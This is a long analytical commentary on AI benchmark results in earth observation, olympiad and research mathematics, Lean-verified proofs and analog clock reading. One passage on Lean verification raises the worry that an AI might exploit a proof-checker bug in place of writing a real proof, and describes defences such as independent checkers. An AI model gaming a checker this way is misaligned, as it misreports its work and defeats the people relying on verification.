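### Earth observation

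The chapter's third research result is that agents answered questions about satellite data with 33% accuracy. *Towards LLM Agents for Earth Observation* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, UnivEARTH, which has 140 yes/no questions based on articles from NASA's Earth Observatory website. One question is whether a river basin in California had more snow on 1 April 2017 than on the same date in 2015. The model had to write code to fetch the right satellite data from Google Earth Engine, an online archive with more than 400 collections of images, and work out the answer.

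Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 33% in the Index is below the 50% expected from guessing because code that failed to produce an answer counted as wrong. Claude's code failed about 60% of the time. Models often failed because they misremembered the name of a data collection. When Claude's code did produce an answer, it was right 81% of the time, which gives the overall 33%. The score therefore mostly measures whether models from early 2025 could use one particular archive.

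In a later version with 408 questions, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the best models scored about 60% when they could see their errors and revise the code. Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, then gave the original 140 questions to newer models without requiring code. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.6% with no satellite data or internet access, and 98.3% with web search and other basic tools.

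The answers are in published articles, and the models appear to have remembered them or looked them up, so the rise from 33% to 98% does not measure a gain in the ability to analyze satellite images. Slonim and colleagues call the test saturated and treat its results as a finding about the test itself.

The results were very different on 44 questions whose answers are specific numbers. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 13% right alone and 88% with access to Google's mapping and satellite tools. On 76 open-ended problems from practitioners, such as estimating flood damage in two provinces of Pakistan, it scored 3 out of 100 with basic tools and 63 with Google's full agent. An AI judge scored these open-ended problems by comparing each analysis with a procedure that three experts had agreed on, so the scores reflect sound method more than correct results. The researchers work for Google and were evaluating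 its product, but they describe the agent's output as a first draft for experts to review.

### What a multiple-choice score shows about doing science

A high score on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that a model knows a field in depth and can use that knowledge in multi-step reasoning. Skilled non-experts did not score far above chance even with web access, so answering the questions takes more than looking things up. A scientist with a well-defined question outside their own specialty would probably get a better answer from a current model than from a nearby colleague.

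But the writer of a multiple-choice question has already done much of a scientist's work by choosing a problem that has an answer, supplying the relevant facts, removing ambiguities and guaranteeing that one of four options is correct. In the question about quantum states, the options differ by factors of ten or more, so a rough estimate is enough. The astronomy agents that overlooked the distance correction failed to notice that a fact mattered when nobody had asked about it, a skill GPQA hardly tests.

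Research also takes many more steps. If a model gets each step right 93% of the time and never catches an error, it will complete ten steps correctly 48% of the time and thirty steps 11% of the time. This would help explain why an agent can earn more than half the partial credit on *PAPERBENCHX* but rarely finish a task. But the calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that check their work. On another of Slonim and colleagues' tests, Google's agent scored 91% on questions that needed one type of tool and 89% on those that needed four.

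Research benchmarks provide weaker evidence for comparing models with people. ReplicationBench, UnivEARTH and *PAPERBENCHX* have no measured human baseline, so a low score could reflect hard tasks as well as weak models. Stanford HAI does give a human baseline for PaperArena, which tests agents on scientific research tasks. PhD experts scored 83.5% and the best agent 38.8%, reversing the GPQA result.

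Even on some problems much closer to an exam than to a research project, human experts were still well ahead of AI in 2025. The same chapter lists PHYBench, a set of 500 original written physics problems with definite answers, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9% and human experts scored 61.9%.

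## Olympiad mathematics and what followed it

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) write proofs that are marked by people, rather than choosing answers from a list as on GPQA Diamond. Each country sends a team of six students who have not yet started university. The contest has six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, each worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. About half of the contestants win a medal and about 8% win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its result that year. A medal is a rough human baseline, though the comparison is with students, not professional mathematicians.

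### From silver to gold

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check proofs, and then translate the proofs back. The computation took two to three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 points. It worked from the official wording, wrote its proofs in natural language and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

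The score rose by the value of one problem. The bigger change is that nobody had to translate anything and the work took hours instead of days. The time limit restricts Deep Think less than it restricts a student, though, because Deep Think explores many possible solutions at once. Google also trained this version on extra theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

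The IMO's coordinators marked the solutions by the criteria they use for students, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, called most of them "easy to follow". The coordinators confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the model or how Google ran it. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. Willison (2025) points out that both systems solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth.

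### Final answers and proofs

The Index reports that models did almost perfectly on math contests that require only a final answer, but most did badly when they had to write a proof.

The evidence for final answers comes from MathArena, which tests models on new contests. Stanford HAI reports that the best accuracy rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December. The chart's data link leads to a single contest, the February 2026 edition of HMMT, a high school tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. No model could have taken that contest in December, so the dates on the chart are probably the models' release dates. The exact top score, 96.97%, equals 32 correct answers out of 33.

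The evidence on proofs comes from IMO-ProofBench, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). In the Index's chart, scores run from 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 91.9% for Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind. Stanford HAI describes the test as 60 problems of varying difficulty, but the chart covers only the 30 advanced ones. The paper reports that the olympiad version of Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7% on the advanced problems, the same as in the chart, and 89.0% on the 30 basic ones.

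The gap between 97% and 7.1% exaggerates the difference between answering and proving, because MathArena and ProofBench use different problems and the Index charts different models on them. Luong and colleagues offer a better comparison because they also gave the same models 400 short-answer olympiad problems.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
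| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (olympiad version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

DeepSeek R1 was seriously weak at writing proofs, even on the easier problems. GPT-5 scored less than seven points lower on basic proofs than on short answers, so much of its low score on the advanced set is probably due to the harder problems. The olympiad model, which Google had trained to write proofs, did better on basic proofs than on short answers. The gap between answering and proving was therefore already closing in 2025, at least for that system.

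GPT-5.1's score of 7.1% is also odd. The older GPT-5 scored 20.0% on the same problems, and GPT-5.2 scored 35.7% at a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.1 may have run with little time to reason, though the chart does not give its reasoning setting.

Google's systems hold the top three places in the chart, and the best system from any other company scores little more than half as much as the third. Google wrote the benchmark, which Luong and colleagues say "played a crucial role" in developing their olympiad model. That may explain some of the lead, but it can't explain all of it, because the same model then solved five new problems at the olympiad.

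Some models also did better on familiar problems. The advanced set has 18 new problems written by IMO medalists, six altered problems from the 2024 olympiad and six unaltered ones from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the 2025 USA problems and 11.1% on the new ones. It got zero on three of the new problems because it failed to respond, but full marks on all three would have raised its score on the new problems only to about 28%. Gemini Deep Think's scores were much closer, at 69.0% and 61.1%.

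### How ProofBench is graded

Each proof earns 0 to 7 points, as at the olympiad. The guidelines suggest four marks: 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt that contains something relevant, and 0 for anything else. Expert graders may give any whole number in between. A model's score is its share of the available points, so 7.1% on the advanced set is about 15 of 210 points, roughly equal to two complete proofs.

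Experts are expensive, so Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It receives the problem, the model's proof, a reference solution and the marking guidelines. Across 14 public models, its average marks correlated with the experts' marks at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The Index repeats both figures and concludes that automatic grading "could be a reasonable stand-in" for people.

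It leaves out a third correlation, 0.87, for 170 internal Google systems on the advanced problems. Those systems were probably more alike than the 14 public models, whose scores ranged from 3% to 66%, and models are easier to rank when their scores are far apart.

High correlations also don't show that the grader marks individual proofs well. Each average covers 30 problems, so many errors cancel out. A grader that gave every model ten extra points could also still have a perfect correlation. In a separate test, models sorted single proofs into the four categories without a reference solution or guidelines. The best, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the experts 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Even with a reference solution and guidelines, the automatic grader sometimes missed large logical errors and marked down correct but unusual proofs. Luong and colleagues used human marks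 for their main results and recommend that people check individual grades.

### FrontierMath

The Index says that FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, "is designed to stay difficult". Its problems are original and can take experienced mathematicians hours or days to solve. The answers are numbers or other expressions that software can check, so a model gets no credit for its reasoning. The Index reports that scores on Tier 4, the hardest level, rose from near zero in 2024 to 31.3% for GPT-5.2 Pro at the end of 2025.

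FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed difficult for about nine months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology site QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement, rounds the score to 98% and labels the test "v2". Epoch AI had revised the problem set, so this score is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of the 66-point rise.

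### Open problems

During 2026, AI systems began to settle questions that no one had been able to answer, unlike benchmark problems, whose writers already know the answers. In May, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow followed in September. Scientific American called it the second solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The magazine also reported a dispute over credit, in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had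 taken up the problem after learning of a method that Buckmaster and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied the allegations.

OpenAI released hundreds of papers on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

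The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on the complaint that most of the papers were hard to follow even for experts, and that anyone could get a better-written version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude. With so many new proofs and so few people able to read them, mathematicians had to rely heavily on software to check which were right.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which definitions, theorems and proofs are code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics. Proofs can use anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, without proving it again.

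Writing such proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of combined work. In September 2026, Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in the 1990s, in 11 days. Anthropic says Claude worked largely on its own, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. That month, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested that few results in theoretical computer science existed in Lean because formal versions would be so much longer than the human proofs. A month later, OpenAI's Unique Games proof came with a Lean version.

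Lean settles whether a proof is correct without anyone having to trust its author or follow its argument. But someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the author claims to have proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because both sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero. Lean would accept that statement as valid code, though it would reject any attempted proof of it.

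Checking the statement can be hard work. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions just to state it. According to Xena, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It has retracted three of the release's 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

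The kernel could also have a bug that lets a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in discoveries of such bugs during 2026, as AI became good at finding them, and a worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had seen no AI do this unless asked to. The usual protection is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, on the theory that they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

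### The Riemann hypothesis

All of these precautions came into use on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper containing the argument. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

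No one could have refereed that proof by reading it, but mathematicians knew within a day that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they certified it. The statement was easy to confirm because experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy, which malicious code in the original could not have affected.

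Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. This version also passed.

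Mathematicians are much further from understanding the proof. Rubinstein's draft guide to it, written with the help of three companies' AI models, is already 265 pages long. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements but does not fully prove any of them, relying on the Lean code for the rest.

The result was also a joint effort. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge on guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In August, about three months before the proof, Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and instead found a lesser result about the zeros, which Anthropic called an unintended byproduct. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

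### Which of the Index's remarks no longer hold

Stanford HAI wrote that leading models "still perform well below humans" at rigorous proofs, but this is no longer true of the best systems. It was already hard to reconcile with the olympiad gold in the same chapter, which a model won by writing proofs for human graders. The remark that theorem proving "remains one of the hardest tasks for AI systems" is also out of date. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who include some of Lean's most experienced users, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* in October that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems". The statement that the best models fail on two out of three Tier 4 problems was out of date by September at the latest. Progress was probably this fast partly because software can check both final answers and formal proofs.

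The Index's claim that most models are far better at finding answers than at writing proofs may still be true. The 2026 results came from the strongest systems, often with a great deal of computing power or expert guidance, so they are poor evidence of how well a typical model writes proofs.

### Limits in late 2026

Announcements of solved problems don't show how often AI fails. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call them "a numerator without a denominator". They add that companies often don't disclose the cost, the amount of human help or the number of attempts. Their benchmark controls all three. Bloom picked its 68 problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty. All 68 are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved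 two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

The score is low, but the test was very hard, since no person had solved any of the problems. A larger budget might also have raised the score. Still, the result suggests that in 2026 a user who spent a few hundred dollars running the best available model on an important open problem should have expected it to fail.

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows a different kind of limit. Elliptic curves have the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its whole-number and fractional solutions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, reported on 19 November that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who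 took part, estimates that he and others searched about 10 billion billion curves.

All the new record curves came from slicing a particular kind of surface, a technique that the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies developed in 2006. Li has since found several more surfaces that work, so the search has produced some new mathematics, but it has not shown whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, whose team found one of the three rank-32 curves, thinks an answer would need "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has such an idea.

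## Reading analog clocks

The other half of the AI Index's headline contrast is reading analog clocks, which most people learn to do as children. Between March and September 2026, the best score on ClockBench rose from about half to two thirds. Clock pictures are useful for studying how models fail because each has one correct answer, and the size of an error often shows which step went wrong.

### How to read 2:35

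Someone reading a clock first has to find the 12 and see which way the numbers run, since a dial may be rotated or mirrored. They then tell the hour hand from the minute hand and judge the angle of each. The hour hand moves 30° an hour and the minute hand moves 6° a minute, so at 2:35 their angles, measured clockwise from the 12, are:

Hour hand: 30 × 2 + 35 ÷ 2 = 77.5°

Minute hand: 6 × 35 = 210°

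Division converts the angles back into a time. The minute hand's angle of 210 degrees, divided by 6, gives 35 minutes. The hour hand's angle of 77.5 degrees, divided by 30, gives 2.58, so the hand is a bit more than halfway from the 2 to the 3. The hour is the last number the hand passed, so the time is 2:35. A reader who picks the nearest number instead will answer 3:35.

Mixing up the hands causes larger errors. *It's Time to Get It Right* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the time a reader will report if they swap the hands. The minute hand's angle divided by 30 and rounded down becomes the hour, and the hour hand's angle divided by 6 becomes the minutes. For 2:35 that gives 7 and 12.9, or about 7:13, which is wrong by more than four and a half hours even though the reader judged both angles perfectly.

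Models sometimes confuse the hour and minute hands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a picture of 2:35 as 7:15, according to *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks and Why That's Important* (2026), a blog post on several thousand trials with two Claude models. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model read 12:20 as 4:00 on a clock drawn by hand for a cognitive test. The two hands were about the same length, so a person might have hesitated.

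A careful reader can catch a swap by checking whether the hands agree. At 7:13 the hour hand would be slightly past the 7, at 216.5°. The hand in the picture points exactly at the 7, at 210°, so 7:13 is wrong. But the difference is only 6.5°, about the space between two minute marks, and a reader who can't judge angles that finely will miss it. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 dials with a single hand, and its estimates of the hand's direction were off by an average of 6.5°. With errors that large, the check would often fail to reveal the swap.

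### What ClockBench tests

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar designed 36 clock faces, with Roman or Arabic numerals, mirrored layouts, unusual orientations and colorful backgrounds, and made five clocks from each, for a total of 180. Each clock comes with four questions, making 720 in all: read the time, add or subtract some amount of time, turn a hand by a given angle, and convert the time to another time zone. Safar keeps the full set private so that it does not end up in training data, but offers a small public sample.

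The allowed margin of error depends on the clock, and is wider for a clock with only an hour hand than for one with three hands. Of the 180 clocks, 37 show impossible times, so a model also has to determine whether a clock can be read.

Safar tested eleven models and five people at launch. The people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. When a model read a clock correctly, it almost always got the other three questions right too, so the arithmetic was not the problem, at least once the model had the right time.

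ClockBench deliberately includes many awkward clock faces. Across the launch models, accuracy was 3.2% on clocks with Roman numerals and 23.6% on clocks with only an hour hand, where the wider margin of error helped. Models also did better on standard dials with Arabic numerals. A ClockBench score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would misread an ordinary kitchen clock, but it is a fair comparison with people, who were tested on the same faces.

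### What the scores count

The launch scores and the later ones are almost certainly based on different sets of clocks. The Decoder gives launch scores for six models, and four of them don't correspond to a whole number of clocks out of 180. All six do correspond to a whole number out of 143, the number left after removing the 37 impossible clocks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.3% is 19 out of 143. The Decoder also reports that xAI's Grok 4 had the lowest score, 0.7%, but technically the most correct answers, because it called 63.3% of all the clocks impossible. Both can be true only if the score excluded the impossible clocks.

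An undated copy of the leaderboard on ClockBench's website gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 18.9%. The scores there all fit a whole number out of 180, so they seem to include credit for spotting impossible clocks. The human score rose from 89.1% to 90.7%, probably for the same reason.

| Date | Best model | Score | Matching count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, as published | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 19 of 143 |
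| The same model on the later leaderboard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.9% | 34 of 180 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 91 of 180 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 120 of 180 |

The fairest baseline for measuring progress is therefore 18.9%, not 13.3%. The counts also show that the 50.1% in the AI Index's top takeaways must be an error, because 90 correct clocks would be 50.0% and 91 would be 50.6%. Stanford HAI writes that people read "correctly formatted clocks" correctly 90.1% of the time. If that phrase means the clocks with possible times, the figure at launch was 89.1%, and 90.1% may also be a misprint.

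Counting impossible clocks also makes low scores harder to interpret. A model that called every clock impossible would get 37 of 180 right, or 20.6%, which is higher than the scores of eleven of the fifteen models in the Index's chart. GPT-5.4 High got 91 right, but up to 37 of those could be impossible clocks, so it read between 54 and 91 of the 143 readable ones, or 38% to 64%.

With 180 clocks, a score of 50.6% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a plausible range is roughly 43% to 58%. This assumes that each clock is a separate test, but every face appears five times. If a model always got all five clocks with the same face right or all five wrong, ClockBench would amount to 36 questions and the standard error would be 8.3 points. The real figure is probably in between. Either way, GPT-5.4 High scored far below people, but a gap of a few points between two models is weak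 evidence that one is better.

### Progress and spread

The September 2026 figure comes from *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter post that reports 36 models on the leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max is first with 66.7%, while people score 90.7%, so in a year the best model closed about two thirds of the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and people. Later models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, may well do better.

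Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because someone had turned clock reading into a benchmark. Every clock has a right answer, and a company can generate as many labeled pictures as it likes. This explanation is plausible and fits the differences between companies. In the Index's chart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.2%, though both companies were close to OpenAI on the Arena leaderboard at the time. If clock reading had just improved along with everything else, the companies' scores should have been closer together. Still, the scores alone can't show that any company trained its models on clocks.

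More reasoning did not reliably help. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its "Instruct" version and 14.4% in its "Thinking" version. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro both scored 11.1%. Changing how much the models could reason also made little difference at launch. This may be because a model reasoning in words cannot recover a detail it missed in the picture. But the two best scores, in March and September 2026, both came from models running at high settings, so a model can reason at length and still read clocks fairly well.

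### How wrong the wrong answers are

When models misread a clock, they tend to be further off than people are. The median error at launch was three minutes for people, one hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest. Guessing would also produce a median error of about three hours, because an answer on a 12-hour dial can be off by at most six. People's average error was 47 minutes, far above their median, so a few of their answers must have been hours off.

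Stanford HAI repeats the error range of one to three hours directly after GPT-5.4 High's March 2026 score, but the range matches the September 2025 launch results. Readers could easily think it describes the newer model, whose errors may be smaller.

### Early evidence from simple clocks

ClockBench's strange faces are only one reason models fail. Seven months before ClockBench launched, *Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) tested seven models on 62 clock pictures, many of them quite plain. The best model, Gemini 2.0, gave exactly the right time for 22.6% of them. Exact matching fails an answer that is even one second off, but the average errors were large too. Gemini 2.0 was off by 1.8 hours, and the three open models were off by 3.0 to 3.1 hours, about as much as random guessing would produce.

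Twelve of the clocks showed a time exactly on the hour, and the seven models got 60 of their 84 answers on these wrong. None of them could read 2:00, 4:00 or 5:00, but six recognized 12:00. Removing the second hand did not help either, although it leaves fewer lines to tell apart.

Saxena and colleagues also showed the models pictures of yearly calendars and asked which weekday a date fell on. OpenAI's o1 got 80% of these questions right, compared with 4.8% of the clocks. The calendar questions may not have tested its vision much, because a model that knows the year can work out the weekday by arithmetic, or remember it for a well-known holiday.

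### Does more training fix it?

Fu and colleagues suspected that models had seen too few clocks showing varied times, since most clock pictures online show times close to 10:10. They tested this by fine-tuning models, or training them further, on examples of clock reading. An early version of GPT-4o, which had failed consistently, read new clocks in the same style fairly well after this training.

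GPT-4.1 could already read such clocks, so Fu and colleagues distorted the dials, as in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and separately made the hands thinner and gave them arrowheads. They measured the model's average error on 150 random times for each type of clock, fine-tuned it on 300 examples of each, and measured again.

| Type of clock | Average error before training | Average error after training |
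|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Distorted dial | 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 minutes | 48 minutes |

The training helped most where the model was already good. Thin hands caused more trouble than melted dials, mainly because the model confused the hands with each other. GPT-4.1 mixed them up on 45 of the 150 thin-handed clocks, and those 45 account for about four fifths of the total error. It never mixed them up on standard clocks. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned to tell the hands apart by their thickness, which fails when both are thin.

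These results come from an early version of the paper. The AI Index cites the version published in *IEEE Internet Computing* and reports that training on 5,000 synthetic clocks improved results on familiar styles but not on real photos or clocks with unfamiliar features. The Index concludes that the difficulty "springs less from training data" than from how models combine visual cues. The early version only partly supports that conclusion. It attributes hand confusion to training data that is probably not diverse enough, which would make data a large part of the problem.

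The Index also says that confusing the hands made a model worse at judging their direction. Fu and colleagues measured errors of more than 80° for the hour and minute hands on clocks where the model confused them, but such errors are nearly inevitable because each hand was compared with the other's position. The second hand is cleaner evidence, with an average error of 25° on those clocks and 5° on the other thin-handed ones. This suggests that the model had broader trouble with the pictures it confused.

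Training on real photographs works better than training on synthetic clocks. Choi and colleagues collected 12,483 photos of clocks on walls, towers, wrists and desks, labeled each by hand, and set aside 5,247 for testing. Meta's Llama 3.2, a fairly small model, read 1.4% of the test photos correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on either of two synthetic sets raised its accuracy to 22% or 23%, while fine-tuning on about 7,000 real photos raised it to 46%.

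Choi and colleagues then tried to stop the model from swapping the hour and minute hands by training it to prefer the right answer in pairs of right and wrong answers. The wrong answer was the model's own if it had misread the clock, or, if it had been roughly right, the time it would have reported after a swap, such as 7:13 for 2:35. This raised Llama's score by only 0.4 points, and the scores of two other models by 1.1 and 2.7 points.

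The gain was small partly because full swaps of the hands were fairly rare by then. When Choi and colleagues also counted swapped readings as correct, the photo-trained Llama's score rose by only 2.3 points. Most of its remaining errors on real photos therefore had other causes or combined a swap with another mistake. Hand confusion explains GPT-4.1's trouble with thin hands much better than it explains Llama's trouble with photos.

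These studies suggest that models can learn to read clocks, but that training on one kind of clock helps surprisingly little with another. IPTC (2026), the Madrid research center behind Fu and colleagues' study, concludes more broadly that more data and bigger models do not necessarily bring deeper understanding. The rise from 18.9% to 66.7% on a private test does not refute this, but it shows that the failures of early 2025 were not a fixed limit.

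### Pointers that stop short of their labels

The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* breaks the task into parts to see which ones go wrong. In one experiment, a pointer on a half-circle aims at one of 19 letters. The pointer either reaches the letters or stops three quarters or half of the way there. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saw 37 angles at each pointer length, five times each.

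| Length of the pointer | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the letters | 100% | 94% |
| Three quarters | 51% | 47% |
| Half | 53% | 27% |

People extend a short line in their heads without much thought. Opus 4.7 made no errors when the task did not require this, but it was wrong about half the time when the task did, and once picked the opposite end of the scale. An hour hand usually stops well short of the numbers, which could be why it is harder for models to read than the minute hand.

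This did not explain everything, although the post's initial hypothesis was that it did. If it had, lengthening the hour hand should have fixed clock reading, but both models got only 29 of 50 readings right when both hands reached the numbers. With the hands now similar in length, Opus 4.7 began to read 3:00 as 12:15, swapping the two hands.

Swaps almost disappeared when the hour hand was red, the minute hand was blue and the prompt explained which was which. Sonnet 4.6 got 43 of 50 readings right and Opus 4.7 got 38. Most of the remaining errors came from reading the hour as the number nearest the hour hand. Both models read 7:45 as 8:45 and 11:40 as 12:40, although a model could state the correct rule when asked.

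Adding the rule to the prompt fixed most of these errors but created new ones. Both models then read 1:15 as 12:15 in all five attempts, apparently because they went back one number too many. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 86% to 82%, and Opus 4.7's rose from 76% to 80%. Each of these clock experiments used only ten different times, so small changes in the scores mean little. The pointer experiment is much larger and its drop is too big to be chance, though it covers only two models from one company.

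### Why generated clocks show 10:10

Watch advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades, and image-generation models have learned to draw clocks the same way. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) prompted 52 of these models for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time. In 67% of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10.

Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave the times in digits, all three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures. Describing where each hand should point did not help, and the share was 30%. Attaching a simple drawing of the three dials raised it to 75%. With the drawing, Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 went from none of its nine pictures correct to all nine, so it could draw the hands at those angles, but not from a written request. Two OpenAI models, by contrast, drew every requested time from text alone.

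Some models also favor familiar times when they read clocks. Saxena and colleagues noticed that some models favored a single default time. In ten photos that Choi and colleagues chose to illustrate failures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 10:10 four times, though none of the clocks showed that time. Drawing a clock is a different task from reading one, however, and Cazzaniga's experiment was not designed to find where the bias comes from.

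The study also contains some indirect evidence that late-2026 models read clocks better than those of 2025. Cazzaniga used two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and a recent Claude model, to judge the generated pictures without giving them the requested times. They put 96% of the clocks in the main study in the same category, such as "correct" or "10:10". Models that read clocks as badly as those of 2025 could hardly have agreed so often.

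This task is still easier than ClockBench. The clocks had ordinary numbered faces, and both models could inspect the pictures closely. The models reported where each hand pointed and a script worked out the time, which avoids the nearest-number error. No person checked the clocks on which the models agreed, and they could both be wrong. The result suggests that recent models can locate the hands on a plain clock, but not that they can read any clock reliably.

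### Other tests of seeing and spatial reasoning

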